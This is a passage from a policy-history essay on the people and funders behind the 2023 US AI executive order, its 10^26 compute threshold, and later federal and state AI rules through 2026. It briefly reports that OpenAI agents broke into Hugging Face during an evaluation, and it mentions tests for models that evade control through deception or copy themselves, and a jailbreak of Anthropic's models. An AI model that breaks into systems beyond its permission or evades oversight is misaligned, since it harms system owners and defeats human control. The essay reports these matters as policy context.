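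The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, took over the programme in 2022. Its founders had started it as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which supplied about $2.9 million in seed money. Good Ventures gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. Co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment written for donors, counts more than 50 fellows and reports that everyone who had finished the fellowship stayed in policy or public service.

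Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Bordelon that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. In an August 2022 document that Bordelon found, Open Philanthropy invited people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks but promised not to expect any particular worldview. The programme seems to have looked for interest in the subject without requiring agreement on policy. The Washington Examiner found that some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI.

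Neither Bordelon nor the Washington Examiner names a Horizon fellow who worked on the order. One may have, since the Examiner lists the White House and the Commerce Department among Horizon's placements, but a placement there is not evidence that a fellow helped write the order.

By contrast, people from two unrelated programmes have said that they contributed. Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023) reports that Avi Gupta, a master's student in computer science, joined the Office of Management and Budget for the summer of 2023 to write guidance on how agencies should manage AI risks, then helped draft the order because the small team there knew about AI. Olivia Zhu, a former fellow in a federal programme for technologists, told the GSA, which runs the programme, that her work had shaped AI policy, including through the order.

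People on both sides told Bordelon that outside networks had influence because Washington had so few technical staff, and Gupta's experience supports that explanation. If a summer fellow could help write a presidential order on AI, experienced specialists from RAND would have had little trouble getting officials to listen.

### Did donors buy the policy?

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows. He compared Horizon to a foundation that funded foreign-policy experts on behalf of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. Both men were objecting to fellowships in Congress, so their objections are not evidence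 about the order.

Hiday replied for RAND that strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its analysis. Zwetsloot told Bordelon that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe.

Bordelon suggested to Schreckinger that donors could influence policy without giving instructions. He understood that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the research subject. When a lot of money goes to one subject, more researchers study it, more think tanks call it urgent, and doubters who might want a grant keep quiet. People who expect AI to develop like any other technology get little money or attention. RAND's guidelines cannot prevent this, because they protect a study's findings but not the choice of what to study. But the claim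 is hard to check, since it depends partly on critics who would not speak on the record.

David Sacks, then the Trump White House's adviser on AI, made a much broader accusation in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he said that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had reshaped American opinion, and cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China but only 39 per cent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for the poll to show the effect of a donor's money. A spokesperson told Fortune that Open Philanthropy believed technology had greatly improved human well-being.

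There is good evidence of access, since former White House officials went to RAND, kept in touch with the government and supplied material for the order. To show impropriety, critics would need further evidence, such as proof that a donor dictated a clause, an official broke an ethics rule or an adviser hid a financial stake. None of the critics quoted here has produced an example connected with the order.

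Fox News also presented a 2017 speech by Matheny as evidence of a plan. He told effective altruists that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" and that even fairly junior staff could have great influence. An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox that Matheny had since deliberately placed like-minded people in government. RAND replied that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants to encourage young people to enter public service. The speech shows an intention to gain influence, but Matheny was recommending government careers to a conference audience, as members of many movements do. Alstott's request for secrecy is easier to criticise because it made it harder for the public to learn who was proposing licences.

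### Did catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that the network's focus was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She worried that legislators would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, said Congress had so little attention for technology that it might act only once. If so, time spent on speculative dangers would leave less for existing ones. Hiday replied that analysts could and should discuss both.

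The order supports Hiday's position, since only about a tenth of its tasks dealt mainly with catastrophe. A year later the administration announced that agencies had completed more than one hundred actions. Its summary, *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration’s Landmark Executive Order* (White House, 2024), covered privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers alongside safety. Raji and Venkatasubramanian were speaking before Biden signed the order and were mainly worried about Congress, where attention is scarcer than in an executive branch with dozens of agencies.

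Their complaint is more convincing if it is about the strength of the rules. The order required AI companies to report on weapons and cyberattacks but placed no comparable requirement on them for bias or copyright. The most likely reason is that the Defense Production Act concerns national defence, though a group more concerned about discrimination might have looked harder for another law.

Bordelon also described a more cynical theory that technology companies promote fears about the end of civilisation to distract officials from rules that would cost the companies money. He told Schreckinger that even critics thought most effective altruists sincerely believed in the danger. Matheny's history supports this in his case, since he was working on threats to human survival in 2009, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

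### Did the rules favour large AI companies?

Open Philanthropy had closer links to AI companies than most foundations have to the industries they study. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Muehlhauser was one of four Anthropic board members in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

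RAND was linked to Anthropic through Matheny. In September 2023 Anthropic named him as one of five initial members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would eventually choose most of the company's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as financially disinterested, and Hiday said that RAND had reviewed the seat for conflicts. Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to preempt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

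During the last weeks of drafting, Matheny was president of RAND, which was advising on rules for AI developers, and also helped oversee one of those developers. He had no money at stake, but he did have a duty to the company's stated mission. That was a reasonable cause for concern even if it changed nothing in the order. Matheny later gave up the oversight role to avoid this kind of conflict, which counts against the view that the arrangement was harmless.

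Moskovitz told Bordelon that any returns from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner, he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. These answers address personal profit, but not whether people who know and like a company tend to write rules it finds acceptable.

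Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would protect them from competitors. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and leave smaller ones alone. Raji's argument is stronger for licensing, because a challenger would have to wait for permission just as it started to compete. But the order exempted any developer whose training runs cost much less than $100 million and required only reports from the rest, so Levine's argument fits it better. Anthropic was also not united behind licensing. Jack Clark, one of its founders, publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

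### How thin was the evidence?

Venkatasubramanian called the network's claims "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely the predicted disasters were. In December 2023, Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee made a related complaint in a letter to NIST about its plans for AI safety research. They objected that organisations often asserted speculative risks or benefits without evidence and published research that nobody could reproduce. According to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body*, a reference to a RAND report made clear that they meant RAND.

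The critics had a point that the evidence in 2023 was weak. A month after that letter, RAND's own experiment found no significant advantage for people who used a language model to plan a simulated biological attack. But weak evidence is a better argument against licences than against reports, because the test results that the order called for can help show whether a danger is real.

Models have since become much more capable, and some opponents have changed their positions. Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026) reported that the administration, which had attacked Biden's safety efforts as burdensome, was considering similar measures. Open Philanthropy's money can't easily explain this shift, given how hostile Sacks had been to the organization, but the shift doesn't make the 2023 evidence any stronger.

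### Cruz's letters and the personnel records

On 1 July 2024 Cruz wrote from the Senate Commerce Committee to the National Science Foundation about fellows whose salaries came from outside government (Senate Commerce Committee (2024)). Agencies had hired only 150 people for AI work but had still met the order's deadlines for the first 180 days, so Cruz suspected that such fellows had done much of the work. He concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside". The letter contains no example of a fellow changing a policy for a funder's benefit, and its figures concern how agencies carried out the order, not who drafted it.

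A footnote in which Cruz identified Tantum Collins as a member of the NSC staff may matter more. It cited a White House document from February 2024. Collins had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023. If he had returned to the White House before the end of that October, he could have brought the paper's wording into the order without RAND's help.

On 13 September Cruz sent Matheny the letter about RAND. He demanded a detailed account of RAND's role, the names of everyone who had worked on the order and a list of related federal grants, all by 27 September. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda* (2024) lists five requests, including one about meetings. RAND does not appear to have responded publicly.

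Cruz asked reasonable questions in the letter but made several errors. He described Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee nine months after Matheny had left that role. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, though Moskovitz and Tuna supplied most of its money. He wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing an AI model, but the reporting duty covered only the largest. Much of the letter was about RAND's research on misinformation, which has little to do with the reporting rules.

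In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on records about Matheny's hiring of Buchanan. The article connects the hiring to chip export controls and does not mention the 2023 order.

The newspaper suggests a conflict because Moskovitz funded CSET and invested in Anthropic around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the government. Anthropic later supported the chip controls that Buchanan had helped design. But Buchanan had argued in print that computing power was important in 2020, before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic's letter defending the controls came in 2025. Buchanan denied breaking any ethics rule and told the newspaper that he had worked his entire career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. The newspaper reports no instruction from Georgetown, CSET or Moskovitz, and it acknowledges that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

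## What became of the provisions, 2024 to 2026

The order's reporting duty was in force for slightly less than a year. On 29 January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had started requiring the reports under the Defense Production Act. When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the department had proposed two rules to make the system permanent but had finished neither.

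### The first reports to the Commerce Department

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, collected the first reports through a pilot survey. Neither the bureau nor the companies have published the confidential answers, so outsiders don't know which firms replied or what they disclosed. In September 2024 the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, a range too wide to indicate what the survey found.

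The estimate came with the proposed rule for regular reports. Every quarter, a company would have had to tell the bureau about any plans for the next six months to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The rule would also have raised the minimum speed of the links in a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

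The bureau had proposed its rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024. The rule kept part of its basis after Biden's order was revoked, because Trump's January 2021 order on identity checks stayed in force.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. In its last full week, the Biden administration had also applied the threshold to exports, controlling the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations as part of a broader rule on AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, two days before most companies had to start complying.

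### Did any model cross 10^26 in time?

When the reporting duty began, the largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. Meta's largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, used less. Meta published its size and training data, so the usual formula gives a fairly reliable figure:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

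By Epoch's estimates, no model on sale when Trump revoked the order had crossed the threshold. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had probably already trained one that had. On 3 January 2025 Musk announced that Grok 3's main training run was complete and had used ten times as much compute as Grok 2's. Epoch estimated that training Grok 2 took about 3 × 10^25 operations, which would put Grok 3 at about 3 × 10^26. Epoch's direct estimate for Grok 3 is somewhat higher, between 4 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26.

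The size of xAI's cluster in Memphis makes these figures plausible. The cluster had about 100,000 H100 chips, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 29 days at a realistic speed. At that rate, a run of 4.5 × 10^26 operations would take about 130 days. Musk declared the run complete 165 days after announcing that training had started there. The cluster's capacity was almost exactly at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

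xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February, four weeks after the revocation. Anyone who goes by release dates will therefore conclude that no model crossed the threshold while the order was in force, and anyone who goes by training dates will probably count one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released ten days after Grok 3, may be another. If it used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as outside analysts suppose, it was at about 2 × 10^26.

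The order covered planned training as well as finished models, so xAI should have reported the run in 2024. It is not publicly known whether it did. xAI had not signed the voluntary commitments of 2023, so the reporting duty was the main federal demand on the company, which was probably the first developer to cross the threshold. The next generation of leading models crossed it too, as the order's drafters had expected, but arrived just as the duty ended. In 2025 Epoch projected that about ten models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

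### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Two days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department announced an AI safety institute, which the order had not mentioned. The department put the institute inside NIST, where it took on much of the testing work the order had assigned to that agency. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on the order at the White House, became its director. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, had founded ARC, the nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. The AI risk community therefore had more direct influence over the institute's tests than over most of the order's text.

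In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers. The institute also drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models but had reached only a second draft by January 2025.

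The agreements were voluntary, so they did not depend on the order's legal force. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". CAISI still had the job of arranging voluntary tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the administration's AI Action Plan gave it more of this work that July. On 5 May 2026 CAISI made further agreements for access to AI models before release, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

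CAISI then lost some of its independence. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that in June 2026 officials told it to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order. The article relies on unnamed sources quoted by the Wall Street Journal.

### The threshold in California and New York

State legislators began using the threshold of 10^26 operations while Biden's order was still in force. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures for models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing in part that smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, with the same compute threshold. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in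 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law.

| | Executive Order 14110 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | 10^26 operations |
| Company threshold | None | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Revenue above $500 million |
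| Safety plan | Report existing measures | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it | Publish a plan |
| Dangerous incidents | No duty | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Commerce Department | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 fine or a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
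| In force | January 2024 to January 2025 | From January 2026 | From January 2027 |

The state laws require more openness than the order did. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks before it releases a new frontier model. It must also send state officials summaries of its assessments of the risks from using models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, which Anderljung and colleagues had proposed in 2023 and the White House had left out. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades its developer's control, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

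California does not require developers to report large computing clusters or announce training runs in advance, so its officials could learn of a dangerous model later than the Commerce Department would have. Neither state requires a licence.

Congress may also adopt the threshold of 10^26 operations. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combines this threshold with independent audits and security testing. Alstott had asked the Senate for much the same combination in 2023.

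### Attempts to override the state laws

Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure in July 2025. Trump pursued the same goal by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

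An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed the courts or Congress. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but that case does not concern compute thresholds. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

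By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The dispute over state laws was still going on at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) reports that EPIC, the Washington privacy organisation, had opposed every federal attempt to override those laws since December 2025.

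### Mythos and the order Trump postponed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that Mythos was the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network in its tests. In 2023, officials and AI companies had put this kind of hacking on their list of things to test for. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, treats the Mythos announcement as the cause of the executive order that followed.

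A draft of that order would have let the government examine the most capable models for up to 90 days before developers gave them to other selected organisations. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives but cancelled the signing hours beforehand. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that he thought the order "could have been a blocker" to that lead.

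The best-known opponent was David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser. Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly called Trump before he changed his mind (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Some industry officials had wanted to shorten the review to 14 days. But not all the companies opposed the order, since several had planned to send executives to the signing.

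The order's supporters are harder to identify. It gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, so support probably came from officials concerned with security and the financial system. Anthropic argued for a stronger power than the draft contained, one that would let the government block unsafe releases, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

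Trump met a small group at the White House on 1 June to discuss the order and signed it the next day without a ceremony. The changes were modest. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, identifies two main ones: the review period fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary was added to the officials to be consulted. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war".

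### What is voluntary in the 2026 order

Executive Order 14409 gives tasks to government agencies but puts no duty on AI companies. Some of those tasks have nothing to do with reviewing models. Agencies must strengthen their own computer systems, set up a clearinghouse to find and fix flaws in software, and prioritise the prosecution of people who use AI for hacking. Section 3 covers the models themselves. As Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets it out, the procedure works like this:

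1. Agencies design a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
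4. The developer may work with officials to choose those partners, which get early access so that they can protect systems such as power grids and banks.

In the third step, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public launch. The government could therefore have a model much more than 30 days before ordinary customers do. Press accounts often leave out the partners and describe this step as 30 days before release.

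Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security, a publication on national security law, explains that this conceded little, because the order invokes no particular statute and so Trump could not lawfully have used it to make companies ask permission.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
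|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Published thresholds for training compute and clusters | Classified test of cyber abilities |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyberattacks |
| Companies' duty | Mandatory reports | None; companies may offer access |
| What officials receive | Information on training, security and tests | The model itself |
| Timing | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
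| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | No specific statute |
| Main agencies | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |

Biden's order had more legal force, but officials can learn more under Trump's when a company cooperates, because they can test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's report. A test of abilities also avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, which is that it can miss a small model with dangerous hacking skills. However, developers can no longer work out in advance whether the rules apply to them.

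The 2026 order is also much narrower. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety to AI security, meaning the protection of AI and other systems from attack. Section 3 does not provide for tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen, copy itself or evade human control, all of which Biden's order had addressed. A test of hacking skill might reveal that AI agents can break into a system, but not that they would do so without permission. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to METR (August 2026), the successor to ARC's evaluation team.

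### Export controls on Claude

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, saying this was the only way it could comply.

According to Transformer, the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The reported trigger was a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Officials feared it would give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. One official said the models would have to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days.

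The department used export-control law, not Executive Order 14409. In 2023, Muehlhauser had suggested export controls on powerful models above a set amount of compute, but here the government published no threshold or test in advance. The government's motives are also disputed, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the military use of its models.

OpenAI was more accommodating two weeks later. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of organisations, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

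The Center for American Progress, which opposes Trump, and Transformer, which is sympathetic to AI regulation, both call the result a licensing system. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political-risk company Stratfor, uses the same word and warns that the restrictions could help Chinese competitors. The label fits what happened in June, when one company lost its models after refusing a request and the next agreed to a similar one. But a normal licensing system has published standards and a right of appeal. The government's improvised version had little in common with the licences that Anderljung and colleagues had discussed, beyond the power to stop a release.

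### The secret framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by the order's deadline. The next day officials explained it to invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order requires secrecy only for the hacking tests and does not specify whether the framework should be public.

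Some of the contents became public anyway. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026) that cheaper models that anyone can download would be exempt. Staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive champions open models, had attended the meetings. The exemption leaves leading Chinese models out of the vetting, though a voluntary scheme for American companies could hardly have covered them. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

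De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to the lack of rules. About 100 organisations had early access by August, and the government had not published how it chose them. She proposes a maximum review period, after which a company could release its model unless officials invoked a specific law to stop it. She also notes that export controls have long combined public thresholds with secret testing methods, so the government could publish the screening threshold without revealing how it measures a model's hacking ability.

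By September a coalition from the left and right was calling for the rules to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) mainly objects that large companies had seen them while most open-source developers had not. Critics had also accused Biden's order of favouring big companies, but any start-up could read that order and check whether it was covered.

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

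The earlier framework remained secret. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published on 9 October, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She recommends that federally funded research centres serve as independent assessors and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Four days later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. British officials had an interest in the answer because their institute had been testing American models before release since 2024.

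## How much the earlier relationships mattered

The Trump administration distrusted the people behind Biden's order, yet by August 2026 it had its own scheme for examining powerful AI models. Perhaps any government would eventually have created one, whoever its officials knew. But contacts formed before 2023 may explain why the United States had reporting rules two years earlier, and why those rules covered dangers that Trump's order leaves out.

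### Three explanations

The catastrophic-risk provisions could have come about mainly through relationships. People who had worked together at CSET, IARPA and the White House were still in government or at RAND when Biden's staff started drafting, and they could have added ideas that nobody else would have. Alternatively, publications may have been enough, because any White House that wanted to act on AI could have read the proposals and adopted the best. Or pressure may have been enough. ChatGPT had alarmed the public and AI companies had promised to test their models, so officials of any background might have turned those promises into rules.

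| | If relationships were decisive | If publications were enough | If pressure was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Detailed text is ready soon after leaders take an interest | Officials need time to find and adapt proposals | Text follows negotiations with companies |
| Detail | Some choices appear in no published source | Numbers and phrases match published papers | Rules stay close to what companies had promised |
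| Access | Former colleagues hold posts and send drafts | People with no link to the researchers adopt their ideas | Newcomers write similar rules |
| Refusals | The group gets most of what it wants, within the law | Weakly argued proposals fail | Anything the companies dislike fails |

To test the first explanation, suppose that Biden, Zients and Reed faced the same public alarm and could read the same papers, but ordinary technology officials held the posts of the group that arrived in 2021, and nobody from that group had gone to RAND. The AI risk community could still have reached the White House through its publications, or through companies that already let ARC test their models. A provision that would have existed even then may therefore owe something to the community, though not to its old contacts in government.

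The three causes could also have worked together. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists five conditions under which networks of experts tend to persuade governments, taken from the political scientist Mai'a Cross. They include a prominent but uncertain issue, access to decision-makers, and an early or technical stage of policy-making. In 2023 ChatGPT made the issue prominent, and the group's earlier jobs gave it access to decision-makers.

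### Speed and technical detail

Biden signed the order less than seven months after he watched an aide use ChatGPT in the Oval Office. Within weeks of that meeting, before officials began negotiating with the companies, Matheny had described to the Senate a reporting duty for them. This timing fits the idea that people with earlier relationships already had plans ready.

The speed of the 2023 order is weak evidence that the earlier relationships mattered, because other governments moved just as fast without them. Trump signed his 2026 order about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and by then the 2021 group had left government.

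The wording suggests that pressure is not the whole explanation. The phrase about evading control "through means of deception" closely matches *Frontier AI Regulation*, and no company had promised anything similar. But anyone could read that paper, so the match does not show personal contact.

Details that no known proposal contained are better evidence of contact. They include the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second, the minimum speed of the links between machines, and the separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. Even with think-tank papers to draw on, the drafters would have needed specialists to work these out, though the details don't show who helped. RAND, which reportedly sent drafts, is one likely source, and the Energy Department, which runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, is another.

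### Who was in the room

Dean Ball, who wrote most of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, says in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that access is so valuable because the person who "holds the pen" decides between the conflicting changes agencies request to a document. He also found that job titles mattered less than being someone others wanted in the room, because few officials had settled ideas about AI. Ball was describing a Republican White House, but former staff from every administration since Clinton's second term had told him the same about titles.

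Buchanan was well placed to have this kind of influence. He told ChinaTalk that he had more control after he began working with the chief of staff's office, although who drafted section 4 is not publicly known. He could also draw on former colleagues at RAND whose judgement he already knew, which matters when a draft is due in days.

Without Buchanan, the White House would have needed another AI specialist, who might well have known the same papers and called some of the same experts. In 2023, many of the people who understood both large models and government had some link to CSET, GovAI or the leading companies. The relationships probably mattered most where a provision depended on experience with chips and export controls, which far fewer people had.

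The refusals are harder to interpret. RAND's allies did not get licensing, for example, but the Defense Production Act's survey power could not have supported it, so nobody can tell whether officials would otherwise have agreed.

It is more informative that officials demanded things the companies had not offered, such as advance notice of training runs and reports on computing clusters. Google, one of the leading companies, did not even accept the basic method of setting thresholds by compute. In a paper that October, it told European negotiators that such thresholds were unsuitable and recommended a code of practice instead (Google, 2023). Google was resisting a law with heavier duties than Biden's order, and may have objected less to a reporting rule. Still, the companies themselves leaned towards more voluntary codes.

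### How the European Union chose 10^25

European legislators also settled on a compute threshold, even though they had no equivalent of the 2021 White House group. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the French presidency of the EU Council added provisions on general-purpose AI to the draft in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make developers test foundation models and reduce their risks, with help from independent experts. Compute entered the debate late, and the figures under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 operations, a hundred-thousandfold difference.

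France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models, but Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach had prevailed. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) noted that by 7 December 2023 a compromise text classed any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as "systemic".

The European Union set its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of the US figure, because it wanted to cover models that already existed. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which cost tens of millions of euros to train. But the legal scholar Hacker (2023) complained that it was too high, since it covered only GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini, and one or two others.

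The European threshold is also lower and brings more extensive duties, including evaluating models, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes. Heim and Koessler explain that a model that crosses it is presumed to pose systemic risk, and that other criteria can lead to the same classification.

The European case makes it less likely that the American threshold depended on personal ties, but the AI risk community was active in Europe too. RCG, a group that works on global catastrophic risks, urged negotiators to use compute because it was easy to measure and monitor, and cited Shavit's scheme for checking large training runs. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits a "Center for AI Governance" with suggesting the method, although its footnote cites only a paper on trends in compute. It also quotes the passage in *Frontier AI Regulation* that offered 10^26 as an example.

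European negotiators could have used Biden's order as a model, because he had signed it more than five weeks before the compromise. Later examples could have drawn on it too. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists a draft Chinese AI law and the work of Britain's AI Safety Institute among the examples of the approach spreading. These cases show that the idea spread easily between governments once it was in print, but not that each government would have thought of it alone.

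The legal routes also differed, because the European Union could add new duties to a bill already under negotiation, while American officials had to find an old statute that a president could use immediately. They would not have learned which statute to use from a published paper about compute.

### Britain's taskforce and summit

Britain is a better test of how long it takes to build useful contacts. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that in the spring of 2023 Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design a government taskforce on AI safety. It also reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May and, after some polite talk about economic opportunities, surprised them by asking about a statement they had signed comparing the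 danger of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three agreed to let British officials test new models before release.

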